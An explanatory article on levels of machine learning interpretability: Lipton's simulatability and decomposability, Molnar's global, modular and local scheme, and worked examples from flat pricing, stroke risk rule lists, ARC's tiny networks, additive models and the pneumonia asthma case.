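# Global, modular and local interpretability of models, and Lipton's decomposability criterion

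## Three levels at which a model can be understood

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a predictive model, a program that takes in facts about a case (a patient's blood pressure, a borrower's debts) and returns a prediction. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition, and a good part of the disagreement is about how much of the model a person has to understand. A person might want to understand the whole model at once, understand it piece by piece, or know only why it made a particular prediction, such as the refusal of one loan. These levels are usually called global, modular and local interpretability. In 2016 Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a requirement for the whole model, which he called simulatability, and another for its parts, decomposability. Later writers use his terms, the global-to-local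 ones, or a mixture of both, sometimes carelessly.

### A model small enough to work with

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as the size of a flat. A parameter, or weight, is a number inside the model that is set by training. During training, an algorithm works through labelled examples, which are cases with the right answer attached, and adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions are close to those answers.

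A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the formula as y′ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where y′ is the prediction, b the constant, the x's the features and the w's their weights. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the features, such as whether a flat is larger than 70 square metres or has more than two rooms, and every route through the questions ends in a prediction. A neural network passes the features through successive layers of multiplication by learned weights, with a non-linear transformation between layers, so a single prediction can take millions of multiplications.

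The following linear model has two features and three parameters:

price of a flat in thousands = 20 + 3 × (size in square metres) − 10 × (number of rooms)

For a flat of 80 square metres with three rooms, the model gives 20 + 240 − 30 = 230 thousand. The minus sign in front of the rooms need not be a mistake, because where buyers like big rooms, a flat with fewer rooms can be worth more than another of the same size. The statistician Christoph Molnar discusses such a weight in *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of his online textbook.

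### Lipton's division

Lipton's 2015 article *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, published on the website KDnuggets, disputed the popular view that simple statistical models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. His example was a linear classifier for diabetes with thousands of features. When a linear model is small, one can list the features that contributed most to a prediction in a sentence. With a million features, each contributing only a little, Lipton doubted that such a sentence would describe the model faithfully. He also distinguished understanding a model from understanding the learning algorithm that produced it, and remarked that people outside the field who ask for interpretability usually want to understand the model.

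Lipton (2016) introduced the terms a year later in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper divides existing ideas of interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a model after training. Post-hoc explanation need not reveal how the model works.

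Transparency can apply to the entire model, its components or the training algorithm. Lipton calls these simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, respectively. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. The flat model does well at all three levels. Anybody can calculate 230 with a pencil, and "three thousand more per extra square metre" is a natural reading of the weight 3, at least at first glance.

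Algorithmic transparency needs more explaining, because it concerns something that no user of the finished model ever sees. Suppose an estate agent has records of a few hundred sales. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of training a linear model, picks the b, w₁ and w₂ that make this sum as small as possible:

S(b, w₁, w₂) = Σ (actual price − b − w₁ × size − w₂ × rooms)²

The sum runs over all the sales. As a function of the three parameters, S is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and any procedure that keeps moving downhill in suitably chosen steps will reach it. Lipton similarly writes that we understand the shape of a linear model's error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. The solution is unique only if the features don't duplicate one another. If every flat in the records had exactly one room per 25 square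 metres, the bowl would become a trough, and many different pairs of weights would fit the sales equally well. A proof of convergence gives some confidence in a system that has to retrain itself automatically on new data. By contrast, Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning's optimisation methods clearly worked, but that nobody understood how or could guarantee beforehand that they would work on a new problem.

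Still, the agent could know everything about least squares and not know that the weight on rooms came out at −10. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the procedure, not of the particular model it produces, so it plays little part in arguments about understanding a whole model, part of a model or a single prediction.

Lipton's notion of algorithmic transparency is about training, but some later work applies the term to prediction. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term to mean understanding the procedure a model follows to generate its output. Its example is k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by looking up the most similar stored cases. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way. It compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and sorts the methods by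 Lipton's three notions. It places linear models under decomposability and decision trees under simulatability, with a limit on the depth of the ordinary trees so that a person can follow them. It places nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency because the most similar stored cases fully determine each prediction.

Lipton's post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, visualisations, comparisons with similar cases and local explanations, which describe what a model depends on near one input. He therefore places the local level under post-hoc explanation rather than treating it as another grade of transparency, although he grants that this division, the main one in his scheme, is not absolute.

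A journal version, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), appeared in the May–June issue of *ACM Queue* and again that October in *Communications of the ACM*. It keeps the same division and most of the wording, and mainly adds doubt about post-hoc methods. Lipton objects that researchers discuss the form and appeal of verbal and visual explanations without any rigorous standard for whether an explanation is correct, and he has a similar worry about some local explanations.

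These notions are distinct because a model can have one and lack another. Lipton illustrates this by comparing linear models with neural networks. Linear models are clearly better on algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with enough features is impossible for a person to simulate, and one with heavily engineered features has parts that nobody can interpret, while a neural network often works from raw inputs that anyone can recognise. Lipton advises defining interpretability before making any claim about it.

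A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested levels rather than separate notions, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. On this view, a small decision tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complicated features is only algorithmically transparent.

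I don't think Lipton's definitions support the nesting.

 

Suppose someone combines size and number of rooms into two unnamed scores, A and B, and trains the model on those. A person can still do the sum in a few seconds, but no one could say what any of the weights mean. A more familiar case is the reverse, such as a linear model with 500 well-named features, where a person can interpret each weight without grasping the whole model. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that reading a model's components requires the model to be divisible into interpretable parts, but doesn't require the user to understand all of it.

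*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) adopts both of these properties from Lipton as design criteria. A biologist should be able to carry out the computation for one sequence by hand in reasonable time, and each split in the tree should correspond to a recognisable sequence pattern.

### Molnar's scheme

The names "global", "modular" and "local" for a series of levels come from Molnar and others. Molnar's original scheme has five entries, each with a guiding question.

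Algorithm transparency concerns how the algorithm creates the model, and Lipton has the same notion under almost the same name. Global, holistic interpretability concerns how the trained model makes predictions. Molnar cites Lipton for the idea of comprehending the whole model at once, but he wants more than the ability to step through a calculation. He also wants to understand which features matter, how they interact, and how the predicted quantity is distributed given the features. He writes that this requires the data as well as the trained model and knowledge of the algorithm. For example, someone who has only the flat model's formula can calculate a price for any flat, but cannot tell what prices the model typically produces, because that depends on which flats there are.

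Global interpretability on a modular level means understanding how parts of the model influence its predictions. In a linear model the parts are the weights, and in a tree they are the splits and the predictions at the ends of the branches. According to Molnar, most models can't be understood at the holistic level, but at least some can be understood at the modular level.

The remaining entries are local. Explaining a single prediction means saying why the model made it, for instance why it predicted a price of 230 thousand for the 80-square-metre flat. For a group of predictions, Molnar says one can either treat the group as if it were the complete dataset and apply global methods, or explain each prediction separately and then list or combine the explanations. An agent who wonders why the model predicts a low price for the size of every flat in one building could do either, and would find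 that the flats all have many small rooms.

Molnar has since reorganized these levels in the third edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which he announced in his newsletter *Mindful Modeler* in March 2025. A new chapter, *Methods Overview*, distinguishes three scopes for models that are interpretable by design. The entire model may be interpretable, though Molnar would reserve this label for very sparse linear models (those with very few non-zero weights) and very short trees, "if at all". Parts of the model may be interpretable, such as single coefficients in a regression with hundreds of features. Its predictions may also be interpretable, as when a tree's answer comes with the list of conditions that led to it.

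The new chapter keeps the terms "global" and "local" but uses them to classify post-hoc methods that work on any model by varying its inputs and observing its outputs. Global methods describe how features affect predictions on average across a dataset, and local methods explain individual predictions. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) had already used the words in roughly this way in *Interpretable machine learning*, though they preferred "dataset-level" and "prediction-level". In this newer sense, a chart of the average effect of size on price is "global" even for a neural network that nobody could grasp as a whole.

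### How the schemes line up

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis, states the correspondence outright: simulatability is Molnar's global holistic level, decomposability is his global modular level, and local interpretability belongs with Lipton's post-hoc explanations. With Molnar's later grouping alongside, it looks like this:

| What one understands | Lipton | Molnar, original scheme | Molnar, current edition | In the flat model |
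|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training procedure | Algorithmic transparency | Algorithm transparency | No entry among the three scopes | Why least squares settles on one set of weights |
| The whole model | Simulatability | Global, holistic | Entirely interpretable | Working out any flat's price from the formula |
| The parts | Decomposability | Global, modular | Parts interpretable | What the 3 and the −10 mean |
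| One prediction | Local explanation, under post-hoc | Local, single prediction | Predictions interpretable | Why this flat comes to 230 |
| Several predictions | No separate notion | Local, group of predictions | No entry among the three scopes | Why the flats in one building come out cheap |

The rows match only roughly. Decomposability is stricter than anything in the modular column, since Lipton requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation, while Molnar asks only how parts of the model influence its predictions. Murdoch and colleagues' category of modularity is less strict still, because it requires only that a meaningful portion of the prediction-making process can be interpreted independently. A neural network with one readable component could meet their definition but would fail Lipton's.

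The row for single predictions is the loosest. Lipton discusses local explanations as a way to learn something about a neural network whose full workings are hard to describe. But an explanation of one prediction can also come straight from the model's own workings. The prediction of 230 thousand for the flat is the sum of 20 for the constant, 240 for the size and −30 for the rooms, which is exactly how the model computes it. Molnar's current edition allows for this by listing interpretable predictions among the things a model can offer by design.

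*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a progression from local knowledge to the modular level and finally to the global one, where whoever understands the model globally can explain any single prediction. Lipton does not propose such a progression. His paper uses the words "global" and "local" in a remark that a saliency map (a picture of which pixels most affect an image classifier's output) holds only near one input while a linear model describes global relationships, but he does not build levels out of them. He applies simulatability to the entire model and decomposability to its components, so citing decomposability as his criterion for global understanding, without adding "on a modular level", misrepresents him.

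*Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) mistakenly credits Lipton with Molnar's statement that explaining a model's global output requires the trained model, knowledge of the algorithm and the data. In Molnar's chapter, the statement comes directly after the sentence in which he cites Lipton.

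## The case for requiring that the whole model be graspable

Simulatability requires that a person can grasp the whole model at once, because the model will be used on cases nobody has looked at yet. An estate agent who knows why the formula valued one flat at 230 thousand understands only that valuation, but an agent who can hold the entire formula in mind can also predict valuations for other flats. For a flat of 15 square metres divided into six tiny rooms, the formula gives 20 + 45 − 60 = 5 thousand, and the agent can spot this absurd result before anyone relies on it.

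Murdoch and colleagues' definition in *Interpretable Machine Learning* requires that the interpretation's intended user be able to simulate and reason about the model's entire decision process for an arbitrary input. They call this a very strong constraint and think a model can generally meet it only when it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple.

### What a view of the whole is good for

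In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for models that people can understand directly. She takes most of her examples from criminal justice, especially COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm found in data, which she reports is equally accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

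Anyone can read off what this list will predict for any person. It predicts arrest for a man of 19 with a clean record, but not for his twin sister with the same record. It doesn't predict arrest for a man of 30 with three earlier offences, but would if he had four. A defence lawyer could find these comparisons and object to them without needing data on real cases. They illustrate Rudin's point that sparse models (here, models with few rules or features) let people see how variables act jointly. The difference between the twins depends on age, sex and record together, and no statement about "the effect of age" would describe it.

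Rudin draws two more arguments from COMPAS. Its inputs don't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for that themselves, and she thinks many of them may not know this. With a transparent model they would see the omission. She also worries about typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a form with no errors is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so nearly three in four forms contain a mistake. With three entries, only about 3% of forms would.

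These are good arguments for short models, but weaker ones for requiring that the whole model be graspable. A judge could learn from a published list of inputs that the current charge is missing, and the number of typing errors depends on how many boxes the form has, not on the formula. The example of the twins is a better argument for being able to grasp the whole model.

When a model is too complex to grasp, the usual substitute is a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation can never be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and when something goes wrong there are two models to troubleshoot. She does not demand full transparency everywhere, however, and describes a spectrum from models in which we understand how all the variables relate jointly to models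 with some light constraint, such as requiring the output to rise with a certain variable. She also says that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others.

### From contemplating a model to calculating with it

Lipton suggests that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which implies that an interpretable model is simple. Because "contemplate" is vague, he then asks whether a person could work through the model's calculations in reasonable time. He notes that this agrees with the common opinion that a linear model with non-zero weights on only a few inputs is easier to interpret than one with non-zero weights on all of them.

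Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he doesn't think this matters much, because human cognition is so limited that the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude. A rough calculation supports him. If a multiplication on paper takes ten seconds, the flat model takes about twenty seconds. A thousand multiplications take nearly three hours, and people could disagree about whether that is reasonable. Ten million, a small number for a neural network, would take more than three years without sleep, which no one would call reasonable.

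*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tries to remove the subjectivity by separating the mathematical properties of interpretability from the choices that depend on the user. It argues that once the premises are fixed, a model's degree of interpretability is a formal property that researchers can check without a user study. This is only partly true of simulatability, because the number of multiplications is a fact about the model, but someone still has to choose whether the time limit is three minutes or three hours. The paper also leaves to user studies the claim that matters most here, that a human can correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

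The word "simulatability" has also acquired another meaning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it for the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs after receiving explanations of the model, and traces this usage to 2016, the same year as Lipton's. Early experiments on simulatability in this sense used human subjects, while recent ones often use a language model instead. A network with billions of parameters could be highly simulatable in this sense if the explanations were good enough, even if nobody had stepped through any of its calculations. Lipton's notion applies to the model itself, without the aid of explanations.

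### Size, and work per prediction

Lipton noticed that a decision tree can be too large to contemplate as a whole even when a person can easily calculate a single prediction with it. He therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction.

Take a full binary tree of depth 10, in which every route passes through ten yes-or-no questions. There is one question at the top, two on the next level, then four, and so on up to 512:

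1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 decision nodes

A balanced decision tree with 1,024 predictions needs only ten comparisons to reach the one for any given flat, because each comparison rules out half of the remaining tree. A linear model has to use every feature, so with 1,000 features each prediction takes 1,000 multiplications and as many additions.

| Model | Size | Work for one prediction |
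|---|---|---|
| The flat model | 3 parameters | 2 multiplications |
| Linear model with 1,000 features | 1,001 parameters | 1,000 multiplications |
| Full binary tree of depth 10 | 1,023 questions, 1,024 predictions | 10 comparisons |
| Full binary tree of depth 20 | 1,048,575 questions, 1,048,576 predictions | 20 comparisons |

The linear model and the smaller tree are about the same size, but making a prediction takes a morning with the linear model and about a minute with the tree. If only the work per prediction mattered, even the tree with a million questions would count as interpretable.

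That would be a strange result for anyone who wants the whole-model standard for the sake of foresight. From ten comparisons, the agent learns what the tree does with one flat. To know what it does with every possible flat, the agent has to take in all 1,024 endings, so foresight depends on the tree's size. The less demanding subtype suits someone else, such as an official who has to check by hand, on appeal, that the model produced the disputed answer.

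### A model that passes

Doctors have long used models small enough to grasp as a whole. CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) set out to learn a replacement from the records of 12,586 patients, 1,786 of whom had a stroke within a year of their diagnosis. They gave their algorithm 4,148 candidate factors covering drugs, medical conditions, age and gender. The algorithm favours short lists of if-then rules, in which the first rule that fits the patient gives the risk.

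| Patient's history | Risk of stroke within a year | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (indicates an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
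| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Anyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

For a woman of 75 who has had a mini-stroke and has no other condition on the list, a doctor passes over two lines and stops at the third, which gives a risk of 23.8%. No patient needs more than six checks. The list therefore meets both of Lipton's subtypes, and a reader who sees the whole list can learn things that no single prediction would show. High blood pressure and diabetes, which each add a point in CHADS₂, do not affect the risk. Patients over 70 with none of the listed conditions all get 8.7%, whether they are 71 or 95. No patient can get a risk between 23.8% and 47.8%.

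Murdoch and colleagues use this list as their example of a simulatable model and write that even non-technical practitioners can quickly understand it. This is their own judgement, not the result of a trial with doctors.

The list also predicts fairly well. Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who went on to have a stroke than to a random patient who didn't (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They trained on five splits of the data and got a seven-line list each time. The lists averaged 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂ and 0.774 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

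Letham and colleagues closed the remaining gap by averaging the predictions of a large collection of such lists, weighted towards the likelier ones, which reached 0.775. But they concede that the resulting classifier is no longer interpretable. Each list in the collection is about as easy to read as the one above, but a reader can't hold them all in mind at once, and this is the difficulty that the whole-model standard is about.

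### No kind of model passes automatically

The stroke list passes because it is short. A list of 5,000 rules would have the same form, but no doctor could use it. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. The definitions of these families do not limit size, so each family includes models that no person could simulate. A neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, on the other hand, has only 13 parameters and takes nine multiplications, less than a hundredth as many as the linear model with 1,000 features. Lipton concludes that a large enough linear model, rule list or tree could be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network.

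This is plainly correct about calculation, but it leaves open whether someone who has worked through a compact network's calculations then understands the network. There is now some evidence on that question.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI safety, released a collection of tiny neural networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes its researchers' attempts to understand three of them fully. Each network reads a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and must give the position of the second-largest number.

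The smallest of the three networks has 10 parameters and handles sequences of two numbers, so it must pick the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts, and ARC can explain why. The network divides the plane of possible input pairs into six wedges, and within each wedge it compares a fixed multiple of the first number with a fixed multiple of the second. In four wedges, the answer is right as long as the correct multiple is the larger. In the other two, the multiples would have to be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. This difference produces an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

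A network with 32 parameters, for sequences of three numbers, took more effort to understand, and ARC thinks it has more or less succeeded. The third network has 432 parameters, handles sequences of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of its sixteen hidden units do. Several of these track the largest number so far, leaving out one or another of the numbers. Most of the other units are more densely connected, and the researchers have not found a full explanation of the network. In August 2026, the abstract of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), still described networks of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

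The 432-parameter network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications per prediction. At ten seconds each, a patient person could do them in a long working day, only about three times as long as the linear model with 1,000 features would take. They would then know the network's output for one sequence but have very little idea what it would output for another.

ARC sets a high bar by asking for a deduction of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on samples, which Lipton never required. But the argument for the whole-model standard was that it lets people predict how a model will behave on untried inputs, and ARC's demand is closer to that than pencil-and-paper simulation is. Stepping through every calculation tests patience as well as understanding, and a person can do it for a small neural network without understanding how the network works.

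### Whether the whole has to fit in the mind's eye

Molnar argues in *Scope of Interpretability* that most models can't be understood as a whole, for two reasons. A model with more than a handful of parameters probably won't fit into an average person's short-term memory. And people can't imagine a space of more than three dimensions, so nobody can picture even a linear model with five features. Rudin cites a similar memory limit, of seven items give or take two, but uses it to argue for building sparse models.

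The flat model has only two features, floor area and number of rooms, so people can picture its predictions as a tilted plane in three dimensions. A third feature, such as the distance to the nearest station, would require a fourth dimension. But the stroke list uses six features (age and five conditions), and a doctor can still say what it predicts for any patient. So a person can grasp a model without being able to picture it.

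Tim Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, describes how people can understand a function without drawing it. *ML interpretability* (Räz 2024) is about understanding the function that a trained model computes, that is, which outputs it gives for which inputs. Räz says that people grasp such a function to the extent that they can, for example, tell how changing an input changes the output, or anticipate its general behaviour without calculating. On this view, understanding comes in degrees. Drawing a function helps, but Räz finds it implausible that linear models become entirely uninterpretable as soon as they have too many variables to draw.

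People grasp a linear function, he argues, from its form. If one feature xᵢ goes up by an amount d and the others stay as they are, then

f(x₁, …, xᵢ + d, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) = wᵢ × d

and none of the x's appear on the right-hand side. In the flat model, ten more square metres add 30 thousand to the price of a studio and 30 thousand to the price of a palace. Räz puts this by saying that the local shape of the function is also its global shape, a property that only linear functions have. It disposes of Molnar's five-feature example rather neatly. Six predictions are enough to recover that whole model: one for some starting case, and one more for each feature after changing it alone. Every other prediction follows by addition, and nobody has to imagine a five-dimensional anything.

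A tree is quite different. Its function is

f(x) = Σ cᵢ × I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

where the Rᵢ are the regions into which the questions divide the possible inputs, cᵢ is the prediction for region Rᵢ, and I is 1 if the case lies in that region and 0 if it doesn't. What the tree predicts in one region tells us nothing about the others, so a person can't start from one case and extrapolate. They have to begin at the top, with the way the questions divide up all the inputs, and then attach a prediction to each region. The stroke list, which is in effect a lopsided tree, works like this. It sorts all patients into seven groups, and because the thousands of factors it doesn't mention have no influence, the reader can forget about them.

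This account also suggests why ARC's 432-parameter network is so hard to understand, since neither of Räz's routes works for it. Like the smallest network, it is made up of linear pieces, so its behaviour near one input does not carry over to inputs in other pieces. It does divide its inputs into regions, but ARC notes that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and no short series of questions describes them.

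Räz's graded view gives up some precision. He finds that interpretability falls as a model gets more inputs, as it gets bigger, as the effects of single features become less linear, and as interactions (effects of one feature that depend on the value of another) become more complicated. These factors don't reduce to one score. A small tree can contain interactions among several features and still be readable, because the interactions are only a sequence of yes-or-no questions, while a model without interactions can have very irregular curves. A pass mark for whole models would require a single scale, and Räz doubts that there is one.

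Räz also accepts part of what Lipton and Molnar say about size. He grants that with enough features, we may lose our overall grasp of a model's behaviour even if we understand how linear models work in general. Someone who has studied a linear model of house prices with 1,000 features may know exactly how much an extra square metre adds to the predicted price of any house. But they would still have to do the 1,000 multiplications to tell whether a particular house's predicted price is above or below 200 thousand.

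## The case for requiring that each part make sense

Someone who can't work out a 1,000-feature model's predictions in their head may still know what each of its weights means. Under decomposability, this knowledge counts toward interpretability. Lipton asks for an intuitive explanation of every input, parameter and calculation but sets no limit on their number, so a very large model can meet the criterion if every part can be explained this way.

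The practical argument for this standard is that people can find mistakes in a model's individual parts. A doctor who doesn't understand a risk model as a whole can still notice that one of its numbers has the wrong sign.

### Inputs, parameters and calculations

In Lipton's examples, a node in a decision tree might correspond to a plain description, such as all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome. He gives no separate example of a calculation, but the flat model has one. The product 3 × 80 is what the size of an 80-square-metre flat contributes to its price, and an estate agent would recognise every quantity in the formula.

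A neural network with the same two inputs would fail the decomposability criterion because of its parameters and calculations. One of its hidden units might compute 0.7 × size − 12.4 × rooms + 3.1 and replace any negative result with zero. That quantity has no ordinary name, and the next layer combines it with several others like it.

The inputs matter most, because every other explanation refers to them. If the column for size were called V7, the weight of 3 would mean three thousand more per unit of V7, and the agent wouldn't know what V7 measures. Lipton concludes that some models with anonymous or highly engineered features are not decomposable. A feature is anonymous when the owner of the data has withheld its meaning, as a bank might do before giving customer records to outside researchers. The bank's staff can look up what the features mean, so the same model can be decomposable for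 them but not for the researchers.

An engineered feature is one that somebody calculated from the raw data before training. There may be nobody who can explain it. If a program produced V7 as a weighted mixture of thirty account details in order to compress the data, the original column names won't help much.

Engineered features can also be easy to understand. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a linear model whose sum is converted into a probability. FICO's features include yes-or-no indicators that any borrower can understand, such as whether the average age of a person's accounts lies between two values. Murdoch and colleagues describe a case in which engineering made a model easier to understand. Researchers wanted to detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where clouds and ice look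 alike. With the help of climate scientists, they arrived at three simple features, and a fairly simple model using only those features agreed well with experts' labels. The three features were much more useful to a climate scientist than a rawer input, such as the brightness of a single pixel, would have been.

### Replacing weights with curves

A linear model with good inputs is easy to decompose, but it is often inaccurate, because a straight line can't describe an effect that rises and then levels off. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, looked for more accurate models that would remain what they call intelligible, meaning that users can understand the contribution of each individual feature. Lipton says that decomposability accords with their notion. Their models keep the sum of a linear model and replace each weight with a curve:

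g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the average outcome for cases with these features, and β₀ is a constant. Each f is a curve, called a shape function, that gives one feature's contribution. When the model predicts a quantity such as a price, the link function g leaves E[y] unchanged. When the model predicts a probability p, g converts it to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so can equal the sum. Statisticians call a model of this form a generalized additive model. In an additive version of the flat model, the curve for size might climb steeply up to 60 square metres and then flatten, and the agent would read the curve's height at 80.

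Lou and colleagues demonstrated the idea on artificial data. They generated 10,000 points from the formula

y = x₁ + x₂² + √x₃ + log(x₄) + exp(x₅) + 2 sin(x₆) + random noise

and fitted an additive model. Plotting the six fitted curves shows a straight line for x₁, a parabola for x₂, a wave for x₆ and so on, so a reader who had never seen the formula could tell what each feature does. They then did the same with 1,030 real samples of concrete. Strength depends almost linearly on the amount of cement, but in a complicated way on the amount of water and the concrete's age. For those two features, the slope of a linear model would mislead anyone who tried to interpret it.

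The fitting method they recommend, a form of gradient boosting, builds the curves out of very small decision trees. Suppose the model of flat prices starts by predicting the average, 200 thousand. The algorithm computes the residuals, which are the actual prices minus the predictions, and finds the split on size that best accounts for them. If flats under 70 square metres sell for 40 thousand less than the average and larger ones for 40 thousand more, the curve for size becomes a step from −40 to +40. The algorithm then recomputes the residuals, does the same for the number of rooms, and keeps cycling through the features. Each tree adds a small step to one curve, and after hundreds of rounds the steps add up to a detailed shape. Because each tree uses only one feature, the model can't contain interactions.

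An older method fits smooth curves called splines, with a penalty for wiggliness. Spline plots are more pleasant to look at, but they can smooth away real jumps. As examples of such jumps, Lou and colleagues point out that water freezes at a definite temperature and that people who grant loans or choose medical procedures often apply thresholds.

The accuracy lost by using an additive model depends on the data. On the concrete samples, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 10.43 for linear regression, 4.89 for the best additive method and 4.98 for random forests. In classifying letters as belonging to the first or second half of the alphabet, the additive model was wrong 17% of the time and random forests 6%. Lou and colleagues attribute such gaps to interactions between features, which random forests can represent but sums of single-feature curves can't.

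### Adding pairs of features

A year later, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added terms for selected pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Two features interact only if no sum of separate curves can reproduce their joint effect. For example, x₁ and x₃ seem to interact in the function log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, but log(x₁²x₃) equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), which is a sum of two curves. Only x₂ and x₃ need a joint term. A heat map can show such a term, with one feature along each side and a colour for the contribution of every combination. Joint terms are limited to pairs because there is no equally simple picture of a term with three features.

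With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, too many to fit in full when n is large. The researchers therefore rank the pairs with a quick test. After fitting the single-feature curves, they cut the range of each feature in a pair once, which divides the plane of their combinations into four quadrants, and use the average residual in each quadrant as the prediction. They try every position of the two cuts and record the smallest remaining error. The pairs with the least error are the best candidates. On many of the datasets in the study, models with a small number of pairs were nearly as accurate as the best unrestricted models.

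This work may explain why some people now use "decomposable" for any model whose output is a sum of contributions. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a survey of models that stand in for expensive engineering simulations, define the word in this way. They add that it isn't the same as interpretability, since some models split into components that are themselves hard to interpret. In fact almost any function can be written as such a sum if the sum may be long enough:

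f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₘ(x₁, …, xₘ)

With 46 features, the full sum has 2⁴⁶ terms, or about 70 trillion, and the last term involves all 46 features at once. Additive models are readable because they include only terms that people can draw. Lipton's definition doesn't require a sum, so a decision tree with plainly worded questions can satisfy it.

### The pneumonia study

The best-known case for reading a model part by part comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system in the project,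 which learned if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern in the data was real. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But the rule was dangerously wrong for triage, because the hospital needed to know how asthmatic patients would fare if it sent them home, whereas the data showed how they fared after aggressive treatment. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the care that made their risk low.

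The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

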